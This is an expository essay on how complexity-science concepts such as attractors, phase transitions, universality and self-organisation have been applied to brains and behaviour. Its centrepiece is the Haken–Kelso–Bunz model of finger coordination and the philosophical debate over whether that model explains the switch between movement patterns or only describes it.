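# Emergence, nonlinearity, self-organisation and universality as explanations of brains and minds

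## What the terms mean and what they are meant to explain

Complexity science is the study of systems in which many parts interact and the whole shows an order that no single part contains. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians developed most of its concepts by studying magnets, lasers, heated fluids and reacting chemicals. Since about the 1980s, some psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have used these concepts to explain facts about brains and behaviour.

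The puzzle is how so many parts act together when nothing directs them. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and perhaps 200 trillion connections between them, according to *May the 4C's be with you* (Hancock, Rosas and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on the resting brain. Each neuron exchanges signals with only a tiny fraction of the others, and nobody has found a cell that controls the rest. Yet the brain's activity as a whole is highly structured, even when a person lies still in a scanner with no task. A similar puzzle is how a swarm of bees settles on one nest site without a leader.

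Philosophers call an explanation mechanistic if it lists a system's parts and shows how their organised activities produce the result. Complexity scientists often look instead for a variable that describes the pattern of the whole and a law for how that variable changes. Their terms can be vague. *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022) collects eight proposals for thinking about brains without comparing them to computers, and its glossary describes emergence as a term with "little agreement on its exact meaning". It helps to define the terms first using examples simpler than brains.

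### Nonlinearity, attractors and bifurcations

The logistic map is a rule for computing a number from the one before it:

x(t+1) = r · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

In a nonlinear system, the response is not proportional to the input, so the effects of separate causes do not simply add. An example is the logistic map, which ecologists use as a toy model of a population that breeds once a year. It gives next year's population as rx(1 − x), where x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, r (between 0 and 4) sets how fast the population grows, and 1 − x represents crowding. When r is 2.9, a population of 0.2 becomes 0.464 the next year. A population of 0.4 becomes 0.696, well short of twice 0.464, and a population of 0.8 also becomes 0.464.

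When the rule is applied repeatedly at r = 2.9, x settles at about 0.655 from any starting value between 0 and 1. It returns there after a small disturbance because each step multiplies a small deviation by 2 − r, here −0.9, so the deviation changes sign and shrinks. An attractor is a state or pattern to which a system returns after small disturbances. At r = 3.1 the multiplier is −1.1, so small deviations from the resting value grow, and x settles into a cycle, also an attractor, that alternates between 0.558 in bad years and 0.765 in good years.

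The switch happens at r = 3 and is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors as some quantity, called the control parameter, passes a critical value. Here the control parameter is r, which is only a growth rate and does not specify alternation. Further increases in r produce cycles of four values, then eight, and eventually chaos. At r = 3.7, two populations that start at 0.5 and 0.5001 stay close for a while and then follow entirely different courses.

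### A magnet and a pan of oil

Unlike the logistic map, which has a single variable, a piece of iron has an enormous number of atoms. Each atom is a small magnet, and neighbouring atoms have less energy when they point the same way. Above 770 °C, heat jostles them so hard that they point in all directions and their effects cancel. Below that temperature they line up, at least within large regions of the metal. Physicists track this change with an order parameter, a variable that describes the pattern of the whole system. Here the order parameter is the magnetisation, which is the average alignment of the atoms, and the control parameter is temperature.

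A phase transition is a qualitative change in the collective state of a system of many parts. Hancock and colleagues distinguish two sorts. In one, a property of the system jumps, as density does when water freezes. In the other, the property changes smoothly, as magnetisation does when iron cools through 770 °C and it grows from zero. Right at that transition, the iron's magnetisation fluctuates strongly, a very weak external field has a very large effect, and patches of aligned atoms occur in every size. This condition, in which fluctuations occur on all scales, is called criticality. Hancock and colleagues also treat "bifurcation" and "phase transition" as the mathematician's and the physicist's words for the same thing. The terms are not quite equivalent, since the logistic map bifurcates without having many parts. Scientists who study coordinated movement use "phase transition" even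 more loosely, whenever one pattern abruptly replaces another.

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau found in 1937 a simple way to see what happens to the symmetry. Consider a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down. Write m for its magnetisation, T for its temperature and Tc for the critical temperature. Near Tc its free energy, which is at a minimum when the magnet is in equilibrium, is roughly

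F(m) = a(T − Tc)m² + bm⁴

with a and b positive. Only even powers of m appear, because the physics is the same with up and down exchanged. Above Tc the curve has one valley, at m = 0. Below Tc it has a hump there and two equally deep valleys, at m = ±√(a(Tc − T)/2b). The magnet ends up in one of the two although the law favours neither, and random jostling settles which. This is spontaneous symmetry breaking, the appearance of a state less symmetrical than the laws that govern it. If an external field h points upward, the free energy gains a term −hm and the "up" valley is deeper from the start. Then the symmetry breaking is explicit, because a built-in difference has removed the symmetry.

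A magnet needs no supply of energy to stay magnetised. A fluid heated from below is different. Put a thin layer of oil between two plates and warm the lower one. The oil at the bottom becomes lighter and tends to rise, while viscosity and the leakage of heat hold it back. The balance between these effects is the Rayleigh number,

Ra = gαΔT·d³/(νκ)

where ΔT is the temperature difference between the plates, d the depth of the layer, g gravity, α the oil's thermal expansion, ν its viscosity and κ the rate at which heat diffuses through it. While Ra is below about 1,708 the oil stays still and merely conducts heat. Above that value it begins to turn over in regular rolls, each roughly as wide as the layer is deep.

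The heater supplies energy evenly, so it does not impose the pattern of rolls, and each molecule responds only to its surroundings. Self-organisation is the formation of order through interactions among the parts, without any part or outside agent specifying the result. Kelty-Stephen and colleagues stress that the moving particles drive the rolls and the rolls also constrain how the particles can move. The pattern disappears when the heating stops, whereas an engine keeps its shape when the fuel runs out.

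### Universality

Landau's formula implies that magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance below Tc. Experiments disagree. In real magnets whose atoms point along a single axis, the magnetisation close to Tc follows

m ∝ (Tc − T)^β, with β ≈ 0.33

This is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Such a relation has no typical scale. Doubling the distance below Tc raises the magnetisation by about a quarter, whether the distance was a tenth of a degree or a thousandth.

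Carbon dioxide sealed in a strong vessel at the right density separates into liquid and vapour below 31 °C. As the temperature rises towards 31 °C, the two become more alike, and the difference between their densities vanishes with the same exponent as in the magnet, 0.33. The magnet's atoms are fixed in a crystal while the fluid's molecules move about, and the forces between them have different origins, but these differences do not affect the exponent. Universality is this occurrence of the same large-scale behaviour in systems made of different things. *Emergent complexity* (2008) points out that the likeness can extend to the numbers. A river delta looks like a tree, but that alone is weak evidence that they have anything in common.

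The explanation came in the early 1970s, chiefly from the American physicist Kenneth Wilson. It relies on coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer variables by grouping its detailed states. The method replaces each small block of atoms with its average, rescales the system, and repeats. Near the critical point, most details of the forces matter less with each round. The features that still matter are the number of dimensions of space, the number of independent directions in which the order parameter can point, and whether the forces are short-range. Iron differs in the number of directions, because its atoms can point any way in space, and its exponent is about 0.37. The theory therefore also shows which systems will behave differently. A model that keeps only the features that still matter is an example of what philosophers call a minimal model.

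### Weak and strong emergence

Magnetisation and convection rolls are emergent in the sense that nobody could find them by examining a single atom or molecule. But the word covers two different claims. A behaviour of the whole is weakly emergent if it is novel and yet follows from the parts and their interactions, even if deriving it requires simulating the system step by step. A property or power is strongly emergent if it does not follow from the parts and their interactions even in principle.

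Definitions in the literature often shift between weak and strong emergence. *Critical brain dynamics at large scale* (2012) defines emergent patterns as collective patterns that we cannot derive from the equations of the individual parts. Our inability to derive them could reflect a limit of our mathematics or a fact about the world. The definition also leaves out interactions between the parts, and hardly anyone expects to derive a convection roll from one molecule without its neighbours. Hancock and colleagues go further and hold that the brain's large-scale behaviour cannot be understood purely in terms of neuron-to-neuron interactions. Magnets and heated oil support only the weak claim. Whether anything is strongly emergent is disputed, but an explanation by order parameters does not depend on the answer.

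### From Ashby to Favela

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby introduced the word "self-organizing" to modern science in 1947. His principle was that a deterministic system, left alone, moves towards an attractor, and that from then on its parts behave as if adapted to one another. He built a machine, the homeostat, to illustrate this. After a disturbance, its four linked galvanometers moved until they settled into one of many stable arrangements. *How can we think the complex?* still follows Ashby and holds that any dynamical system can self-organise. This is surely too broad, because a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl reaches an attractor without any order forming among parts.

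In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, Turing (1952) asked how a round embryo acquires a shape. A perfectly spherical ball of cells under symmetrical laws should stay spherical, so it could not develop into an animal such as a horse. Turing answered that no embryo is perfectly spherical, and that small irregularities grow if the uniform state is unstable. In his example, two cells contain two substances, in concentrations X and Y. Chemical reactions produce the first at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and the second at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, and both rates are zero when X = Y = 1. The substances also leak between the cells, at 0.5 and 4.5 times the difference in concentration respectively.

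Suppose chance raises the concentrations in the first cell to X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02 and lowers those in the second to 0.94 and 0.98. In the first cell, reactions add X at the rate 0.18 and Y at 0.22, while leakage removes X at 0.06 and Y at 0.18. The net gains are 0.12 and 0.04, exactly twice the initial deviations, so the difference between the cells grows exponentially. Without leakage, the same disturbance rises briefly and then dies away. Diffusion, which usually evens out concentrations, here drives them apart because Y suppresses X and leaks away faster. Biologists now call this mechanism diffusion-driven instability, as Page notes in *Do Turing Patterns Provide a Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis?*.

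Turing added that there are usually far fewer new stable patterns than irregularities that can trigger them. He compared this to an electrical oscillator, in which stray noise starts the oscillation and sets its phase, while the circuit determines its frequency and amplitude. He called his model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification", and hoped that he had kept the features that mattered.

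Twenty years later the physicist Philip Anderson used broken symmetry to make an argument about the sciences in general. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone explained it. His simplest example was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns itself inside out some thirty billion times a second, so that neither orientation prevails over time. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate, and a sugar molecule of about forty atoms never inverts. As systems grow, they get stuck in one of their asymmetrical states, and in the mathematical limit of infinitely many parts the transition to such a state becomes perfectly sharp.

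People often cite Anderson's "More Is Different" to support applying physics to minds, but Anderson was more careful. He thought new laws appear at each level, so that psychology is not applied biology, but he allowed that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple physical systems and how it arises in biological and cultural ones.

The German physicist Hermann Haken was bolder. In the 1970s he founded synergetics, a general theory of how parts cooperate, with the laser as its model case. Hutt, in *Synergetics*, describes laser light as a single coherent oscillation that arises out of incoherent ones through a transition. The central tool is the slaving principle, which *The Role of Synergetics in Science* describes as a theorem for reducing a system's variables to its order parameters close to an instability. A standard example has two variables. Let u be the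 size of a pattern that grows or shrinks slowly, at a rate λ near zero, and let s be something that decays quickly, at a rate γ:

du/dt = λu − us

ds/dt = −γs + u²

Since s adjusts much faster than u changes, it is always close to u²/γ. Put that into the first equation and s drops out:

du/dt = λu − u³/γ

If λ is negative, the pattern dies away, and if λ is positive, it settles into one of two equivalent states, u = ±√(λγ), like the two valleys of the magnet. In a laser, eliminating the fast variables in the same way removes a vast number of them. After a change of units, the equation for u becomes du/dt = λu − u³. This is a normal form, the simplest equation to which all systems undergoing the same kind of bifurcation can be reduced near the bifurcation. The reduction holds only near the instability. Far from it, s may no longer change quickly compared with u, and eliminating s is then unjustified.

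In *Cognitive science as complexity science* (2020), the philosopher Luis Favela draws on synergetics, systems theory and nonlinear dynamics to treat cognition as having four key features: emergence, nonlinearity, self-organisation and universality. He objects that cognitive scientists have traditionally analysed their data with linear statistics, even though cognitive systems are nonlinear. Hancock and colleagues also name four properties of complex systems, but they list the multiplicity and interdependence of the parts instead of universality. The abstract of *Reframing Cognitive Science as a Complexity Science* (2023) mentions emergence, nonlinearity and self-organisation as examples and omits universality. Universality is the most demanding of the four because it requires comparing different systems and, ideally, finding a number they share.

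### Explaining something on its own terms

In his contribution to the collection by Kelty-Stephen and colleagues, Favela says that science should understand brains and minds on their own terms instead of through the metaphor of the computer. He argues partly from power consumption. He estimates that SpiNNaker, a computer with over a million processor cores that imitates networks of neurons, would draw 100 megawatts, while the brain draws 20 watts. His premise that a ten-core laptop draws 100 watts gives about 10 megawatts, not 100. The gap would still be huge, but it would not show that the brain does not compute, because an efficient device and a wasteful one can carry out the same computation. His proposal to understand brains and minds on their own terms therefore needs other support.

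The phrase "on its own terms" also needs a more precise meaning, because it could mean almost anything. The magnet suggests three requirements: a measurable variable at the level of the phenomenon, such as magnetisation; a law for that variable; and a reason why many lower-level details can be ignored, without which the law is only a convenient summary of the data. An explanation can meet these requirements and still refer to parts. *Understanding Cognition via Complexity Science* contrasts complexity science with mechanistic frameworks, which it associates with linearity, localised functions and the dominance of components. Yet physicists derive the rolls in heated oil from the fluid's equations of motion, even though the system is nonlinear and the rolls belong to no single component.

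Three questions, then, for any explanation of this kind.

A magnetometer measures magnetisation, a collective variable, more or less directly, but no instrument does this for the collective state of a brain. Researchers compute that state from recordings, and the filters and thresholds they choose may be responsible for some of what they find.

An explanation should predict something beyond the data that researchers fitted it to, because an equation with a few adjustable constants will fit most smooth curves. The equation for u above makes the riskier prediction that recovery from small disturbances should become slower and slower as the transition approaches, because they fade at a rate set by the size of λ, which is close to zero just before the pattern appears. Someone who thinks that a central controller switches from one pattern to another has no particular reason to expect this slowing.

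An explanation that appeals to universality has to show which details are irrelevant, and leaving a detail out of a model does not show that it makes no difference. For magnets and fluids, Wilson's method shows which details are irrelevant. It also identifies the few that matter, which explain why iron has its own exponent. A neuroscientist who applies the vocabulary of magnets to neurons, fingers or bees has to show again, for that system, which details are irrelevant.

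## The phase transition in two moving fingers

The best-known application of Haken's ideas to behaviour concerns two wagging fingers. In experiments published in 1981 and 1984, the psychologist J. A. Scott Kelso asked people to move both index fingers, or both hands, rhythmically from side to side at the same rate. Most people can do this in two ways without practice. In the in-phase pattern, the same muscles on both sides contract together, so the fingers move towards each other and then apart. In the anti-phase pattern, one finger bends while the other straightens, so the two move in parallel like windscreen wipers.

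The participants started slowly in one of these patterns and then sped up, either at their own pace or to the beat of a metronome. Kelso told them to keep up with the beat and to let the pattern change if they felt it beginning to. In *The motionable mind*, a tribute to Haken, Kelso (2025) lists four findings. At slow rates, people could keep up whichever pattern they began with. As the rate rose, anti-phase movement abruptly switched to in-phase movement. People who began in-phase stayed in-phase at every rate. After the switch, slowing down did not bring back the anti-phase pattern. This last finding is an example of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

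People differed in how fast they could go before switching, but in the 1984 experiment the switch came at about 1.33 times each person's comfortable rate. When Kelso added friction to the movement, both rates fell and their ratio stayed the same. The one exception was a participant who knew about the effect and deliberately resisted it.

Many researchers at the time explained skilled movement by motor programs, stored sets of commands that the brain retrieves and runs. On this account, the fingers switch because something replaces the anti-phase program with the in-phase one above a certain speed. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, compare this to an automatic gearbox. Kelso's four findings do not rule it out. Even hysteresis counts little against it, because engineers commonly design gearboxes to change up at a higher speed than they change down. The evidence against this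 account comes from how the fingers behave before they switch.

### An equation for relative phase

In 1985, Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz published what is now called the HKB model of the switch. Its order parameter is the relative phase φ, how far one finger is ahead of the other in the cycle of movement. φ is 0 when the fingers move in-phase and π, or 180°, when they move in anti-phase. The control parameter is the rate of movement.

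They wanted the simplest law for φ that would allow both patterns. Two considerations narrow the choice. Being a full cycle ahead is the same as being level, so the law must repeat every 2π. And if the two fingers are alike, exchanging left and right, which turns φ into −φ, should make no difference. A landscape built from cosines meets both conditions. A single cosine has only one valley per cycle, so they used two:

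V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

The relative phase moves downhill in this landscape, like a ball in thick syrup, at a speed equal to the slope:

dφ/dt = −dV/dφ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here a and b are positive, and the model assumes that b/a falls as the fingers move faster.

To find out whether anti-phase movement is stable, suppose that the fingers are slightly off it, at φ = π + δ. For small δ, sin φ is about −δ and sin 2φ is about 2δ. The equation becomes

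dδ/dt ≈ −(4b − a)δ

The deviation shrinks if 4b is greater than a and grows if 4b is smaller, so the anti-phase pattern loses its stability at b/a = 1/4. Near in-phase movement the same calculation gives dδ/dt ≈ −(4b + a)δ, so the deviation always shrinks. This also explains hysteresis. When the fingers slow down and b/a rises above 1/4 again, a valley reappears at π, but the fingers stay in the valley at 0 because small deviations from it still shrink.

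The loss of stability here differs from that in du/dt = λu − u³, the equation to which Haken reduced the laser. In the laser equation, the cubic term limits the growth of u, so the system settles close to the state it has left. Keeping the cubic term in the finger equation near the critical point gives dδ/dt ≈ −(4b − a)δ + (a/2)δ³. This cubic term has a positive sign, so it speeds up the departure from anti-phase. No new pattern appears close to anti-phase, so the fingers go all the way to in-phase. Mathematicians call this a subcritical pitchfork bifurcation.

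Haken, Kelso and Bunz chose the equation to reproduce the four findings, so none of this is yet evidence for the model. Fuchs and Kelso also make this point.

### Slowing down and wobbling before the switch

The equation implies that anti-phase movement should weaken gradually before it fails. In the table, a is 1 per second and b falls from 1 to 0.3 as the fingers speed up. The recovery time is how long a small deviation takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

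| b | Anti-phase recovery rate, 4b − a | Anti-phase recovery time | Variance of φ in anti-phase, relative to b = 1 | In-phase recovery rate, 4b + a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per second | 0.33 s | 1 | 5 per second |
| 0.5 | 1 per second | 1 s | 3 | 3 per second |
| 0.3 | 0.2 per second | 5 s | 15 | 2.2 per second |

The anti-phase pattern takes 15 times as long to recover at b = 0.3 as at b = 1. Physicists call this critical slowing down. The variance grows because real fingers never move with perfect regularity. If random disturbances of constant strength Q keep pushing φ about, then close to the anti-phase pattern its variance is

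Q / (2(4b − a))

The variance also rises 15-fold, and the typical deviation rises almost fourfold. Such growth is called critical fluctuations. Each disturbance carries the fingers further because the valley has become shallower, although the disturbances are no stronger than before. In-phase movement should change much less, since its recovery rate falls only from 5 to 2.2.

Kelso, John Scholz and Gregor Schöner tested both predictions. In 1986 they published measurements of the fluctuations of relative phase as the rate of movement increased, and in 1987 they reported how long the fingers took to return to their pattern after a small push. Both quantities grew in anti-phase movement as the switch approached. In *Dynamics Governs Switching Among Patterns of Coordination in Biological Movement* (1988), they give typical values for the constants from these experiments: a = 1, b = 0.5 and Q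 = 0.25, all per second. With these values the model gives a recovery time of a third of a second for in-phase movement and one second for anti-phase movement, with typical deviations in relative phase of 12° and 20° respectively. They say the model's fluctuations and recovery times are of the right order of magnitude. They found closer agreement for the duration of the switch itself, where the theory predicted both the average and the distribution.

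Larger fluctuations on their own would be weak evidence against the gearbox, because a believer in motor programs could reply that all movements become less accurate at speed. But fluctuations fall again after the switch, although the fingers are moving as fast as before, so speed alone cannot be responsible. The model also predicts that the variance multiplied by the recovery rate, which experimenters measure separately, should stay at Q/2 whatever the rate of movement. A gearbox could be noisy and slow to recover near the top of each gear, but someone would have to build that in. Kelso complains in *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination* that "self-organization" has become a vague, throwaway term, but in this case at least it had consequences that the experiments could have contradicted.

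An experiment is unlikely to show the full 15-fold rise. A hilltop at cos φ = −a/(4b) separates the anti-phase valley from the in-phase one, and it moves closer to anti-phase as b falls. It is 76° away at b = 1 but only 34° away at b = 0.3. With Q = 0.25, the variance formula gives a typical deviation of 45° at b = 0.3, so disturbances would already have carried the fingers over the hilltop. The formula no longer applies there because it assumes small deviations. The switch should therefore come somewhat before b/a falls to 1/4, while the anti-phase pattern is still formally stable. Fuchs and Kelso report that such early switches occurred in the original experiments.

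Slow recovery also creates a practical difficulty. Kelso, Ding and Schöner (1992), in *Dynamic Pattern Formation*, a primer for biologists, point out that an observed pattern can be called an attractor only if the system settles much faster than the observation period and takes much longer than that period to move to another attractor. Near the critical point neither condition holds. If recovery takes five seconds and the metronome speeds up every eight, the fingers have barely settled before the speed changes again, and the measured variance will reflect both the settling and the change in speed.

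### Can one derive the equation from the fingers?

Haken's slaving principle lets one eliminate the fast variables near an instability, which is why one would expect a system as complicated as two moving hands to obey an equation with one variable. For the laser, Haken could start from the equations for the atoms and the light, but nobody had such equations for all of a person's muscles and neurons.

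Kelso, Ding and Schöner also doubted that organisms have the separation of time scales that the slaving principle requires. A neuron adds up its incoming signals over about 10 milliseconds, and a reaction that moves the whole body may take only about 100. Their solution was to find a situation in which the pattern changes abruptly, identify the variable that distinguishes the old pattern from the new, and measure how it behaves. The doubt is less serious for the fingers than for behaviour in general, because close to the switch the relative phase takes seconds to recover, which is long compared with either figure. The slaving principle guided the search for the equation, but the experiments do not show that it holds for the nervous system.

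Kelso concludes from the principle that the parts of a system produce its order parameter, which in turn governs the parts. He calls the relative phase an immaterial quantity and suggests that mind and matter might be related in the same way. But relative phase is a relation between the positions and speeds of two fingers, and is no less physical than the distance between them. One can accept that the fast variables depend on it in the equations without supposing that something non-physical pushes the muscles.

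A more modest derivation starts from the movements of the two fingers and ignores what produces them. Leise and Cohen (2005), in *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips*, go through it step by step. A finger that someone nudges soon returns to its usual swing, which an ordinary weight on a spring would not do. The swing also gets smaller as the finger goes faster. And bending mirrors straightening, which excludes terms with even powers. An equation that satisfies all this is

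x″ = αx′ − βx′³ − γx²x′ − ω²x

where x is the position of the fingertip, x′ its velocity, x″ its acceleration and ω the frequency of movement times 2π. The term with α feeds energy in, while those with β and γ take energy out when the movement is fast or wide. The finger settles into a swing of amplitude

r = 2√(α / (γ + 3βω²))

Without β the amplitude would not depend on frequency, and without γ it would become enormous at low frequencies.

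Next the fingers have to influence each other. A spring between them does not give the right result. A coupling that does give it is a force on finger 1 of

−(x₁′ − x₂′)(p − q(x₁ − x₂)²)

with an equal and opposite force on finger 2. Here p and q are positive constants. If the amplitudes and phases change little during one cycle, one can average over the cycle. If one also takes the two amplitudes as equal and fixed, what remains is the equation for relative phase, with

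a = p − qr²/2 and b = qr²/8

The fall in b/a no longer has to be assumed, because faster movement makes r smaller, which lowers b and raises a. The anti-phase pattern becomes unstable when r² drops to p/q. With Leise and Cohen's illustrative constants, the fingertips swing two inches to either side of the middle at one cycle per second. Anti-phase movement fails at three cycles per second, when the swing has shrunk to 1.2 inches. Their analysis also shows that there is no critical frequency if either the damping of the single finger or the coupling is purely linear.

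The derivation has several weaknesses. Modellers chose the coupling because it gives the desired equation, and Leise and Cohen call finding the right coupling a very difficult open problem. Their simulated fingers also take many cycles to switch patterns, whereas real fingers take two or three. The simulated switch is slow because the recovery rate of in-phase movement, 4b + a, equals p, which is 0.05 per second in their example. Kelso and his colleagues' experimental values imply a rate of about 3 per second. Making p sixty times larger would fix the speed, but the coupling would no longer be weak, and the averaging that produced the equation would become doubtful. Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action*, note that all previous studies of the model had relied on approximations of this kind.

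The most serious problem is experimental. If the shrinking swing destabilises the anti-phase pattern, people who make large movements at a high rate should be able to maintain the pattern. Peper and Beek examined this in 1998, in *Are frequency-induced transitions in rhythmic coordination mediated by a drop in amplitude?*, and concluded that they are not. The equation for relative phase therefore has better support than the derivation meant to justify it. Leise and Cohen mention one later attempt to fix this by adding a pair of "neural" oscillators that drive the two fingers.

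### Muscles, perception and the brain

The equation does not explain why in-phase movement is the more stable pattern. In an experiment on movements involving several joints, Carson, Goodman and colleagues (1995) found that a pattern's stability depended on the directions in which the limbs moved through space, not on which muscles worked together. This gives reason to doubt the obvious guess that in-phase movement is more stable because the nervous system can more easily activate the same muscles on both sides at once.

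Franz Mechsner and colleagues (2001), in *Perceptual basis of bimanual coordination*, separated the two possibilities by having people turn one palm up and the other down. A mirror-image movement then requires one finger to bend while the other straightens. If the preference were for using the same muscles, people moving fast should now fall into parallel movement, but they still fell into the mirror image. In another experiment, participants turned two hidden cranks that drove two visible flags. Gears made one flag turn at a different rate from the hand below it, so the hands had to turn at a four-to-three ratio to keep the flags circling together. People can hardly ever do this with their hands directly, but the participants managed it by attending to the flags.

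Mechsner and colleagues concluded that the tendency towards symmetry is perceptual. Their crank experiment shows that people can control a movement by what they see, even when the muscles are doing something very complicated. Muscles may still matter in the ordinary task, where what people see coincides with what their muscles do. The result is awkward for the HKB model because only experiment can show which φ obeys the law. In the palm experiment, the equation still describes the switch if φ is measured by the positions of the fingers in space, but not if it is measured by the muscles. Leise and Cohen list the absence of perception among the model's main defects. The equation also describes people who coordinate their limbs by watching each other, where no muscle or nerve connects the two sides.

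The switch has a counterpart in brain activity. Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people tried to move between the beats of a metronome. As the beat quickened, the participants slipped into moving on the beat, and the phase of the electrical signals changed too, most clearly over the left central part of the scalp. Fluctuations in both the movements and the brain signals increased before the switch.

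This is to be expected if the instability arises in the brain, but also if the brain signals merely follow the movement, since a person whose finger is wobbling sends wobbling commands to it and receives wobbling sensations back. *Traversing Scales of Brain and Behavioral Organization I* (Kelso, Fuchs and Jirsa, 1999) describes an experiment that shows how closely some brain signals track movement. Five people moved one finger either on or between beats that came once a second, while 64 sensors recorded the magnetic field around the head. Two spatial patterns accounted for about 80% of the variation in the signal. The strength of the larger one rose and fell with the finger's velocity, especially during the active part of the movement, both in bending and straightening and both on and off the beat. Fluctuations in such a signal are therefore not enough to locate the cause of the switch.

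### Does the equation explain the switch or only describe it?

Most of the philosophical argument about explanations of this kind has used the HKB model as its example. On one traditional view, called covering-law explanation, to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and the conditions at the time, as astronomers do with eclipses. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, regards the HKB model as a clear case of this. Given the rate of movement and the starting pattern, one can deduce which pattern will follow. The law also covers situations that have not occurred, such as somebody pushing a finger.

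The standard objection is that laws like this one only summarise what needs explaining. Both φ and b/a refer to observable features of the movement, not to the nerves and muscles that produce it. Zednik thinks that covering hypothetical cases does not fully answer the objection, and quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who holds that an explanation must show why the relations in the model hold and when they would stop holding. The HKB equation applies because fingers behave as coupled oscillators, but the equation does not show whether some other system behaves that way.

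David Kaplan and Craver turned this objection into a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces it, and the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. The match may be partial and approximate. The HKB model fails this requirement because φ describes the behaviour itself and nobody has identified what a and b stand for in the body. Successful prediction isn't enough, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

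Nigel Stepp, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey (2011) reply in defence of the model in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*. They accept the covering-law reading and do not consider it a defect. They value the model for bringing many kinds of coordination under one principle and for guiding researchers to new findings. Michael Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, instead question whether mechanistic explanation is always available. It requires dividing a system into parts and giving each its own job, but in some biological systems the parts interact so strongly that a part has no fixed job apart from the rest.

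Russell Meyer, in *The Non-mechanistic Option* (2020), challenges Kaplan and Craver more directly. He applies a widely used test of causal explanation from the philosopher James Woodward: a variable helps to explain an outcome if intervening on it would change the outcome. Changing the rate of movement changes the pattern of the fingers, so the model passes this test without mentioning mechanisms. A barometer reading fails the test as an explanation of a storm, because moving the needle does not cause one.

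Meyer's reply deals with the barometer case but is less successful with a and b. Experimenters can set the metronome, but they infer b/a from how the relative phase behaves and have no independent way to raise b while leaving a alone. The derivation from oscillators would have given them one by tying both constants to the size of the swing, but Peper and Beek found that the model was wrong on this point. A mechanist can reasonably say that their experiment tested the underlying mechanism, and that the equation for relative phase could not have revealed the error.

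Kelso's position in this dispute is hard to place. He defends laws stated at the level of behaviour, and reminds critics that in 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley called their equations for the nerve impulse an empirical description. Craver uses the same example to argue the opposite, because the equations did not explain how the nerve membrane lets ions through, and later research on ion channels did. But Kelso also calls his field a mechanistic science of coordination, and the stated goal of his work with Fuchs and Jirsa was to derive laws of behaviour from brain mechanisms. They compare this with the step from Landau's account of magnets to Wilson's. In *Traversing Scales 3*, Jirsa, Kelso and Fuchs set out to connect the cerebral cortex to the two-finger task in this way.

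Zednik thinks both camps have generalised too far from one case. Dynamical equations can also describe mechanisms. His examples include a model by Esther Thelen and colleagues of why infants keep reaching for a toy's old hiding place, and Randall Beer's analysis of a simulated agent that distinguishes shapes. Some of these mechanisms include the body and its surroundings as well as the brain, and every part continuously affects the others. So an explanation that uses attractors may or may not describe a mechanism.

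The HKB equation explains well why the fingers wobble more and recover more slowly just before they switch, and this explanation would hold whatever produces the shallow valley. It does not explain why in-phase movement is steadier, or why speed weakens anti-phase movement in particular, because a and b only restate what needs explaining. Kelso, Ding and Schöner would add that biologists have found similar rhythms in different invertebrates without finding a common neural circuit, which suggests that some explanations should not depend on the circuit. Philosophers have since developed this idea into a defence of minimal models, but the HKB equation does not show which details of hands and brains make no difference.

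### Letting go and holding on

The claim that the fingers organise themselves depends on the instruction not to resist the switch. Kelso now thinks that researchers, himself included, gave this too little attention. A person who follows the instruction "do not intervene" lets go on purpose. In his 2025 article he argues that the fluctuations before the switch therefore reflect the participant's intention, whereas the model treats them as mere noise. He expected that people who try to hold on to a pattern would reduce their fluctuations, and proposed that the model could accommodate this by letting Q depend on the instruction.

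In an earlier study of intention in this task, Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988) had four people move their fingers at 1.75 to 2.75 cycles per second and switch to the other pattern when they heard a tone. Switching from in-phase to anti-phase took about twice as long as switching back. The researchers represented the intention by adding a term to the model, −c sin(φ − ψ), where ψ is the pattern the person wants. With c set at 10 per second, the model predicted average switching times of 0.85 and 0.41 seconds. They chose c to get the overall speed roughly right, so the evidence for the model is the difference between the two directions. Because c is much larger than a = 1 and b = 0.5, intention overrides the fingers' natural tendencies in this version of the model, and those tendencies affect only how quickly the person switches.

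In *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026) directly compared letting go of a pattern with holding on to it. Ten people moved their fingers to a metronome that rose from one to three beats per second, and eight of them gave usable data. When told to let go, three of the eight still never left the anti-phase pattern, and the other five switched at between 1.5 and 2.25 beats per second. When told to hold on, three of these five prevented the switch and two delayed it, one of them from 1.5 to 2.5 beats per second. Trying to hold on to the in-phase pattern made no difference.

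Trying to maintain anti-phase movement at high rates increased the fluctuations, contrary to what Kelso had suggested a year earlier. The researchers compared the fingers just before the switch, when people were not resisting it, with the fingers at rates beyond it, when people were trying to stay in anti-phase. Their estimates correspond to a typical deviation of about 23° in the first case and 34° in the second. They conclude that intention both deepens the anti-phase valley and strengthens the disturbances.

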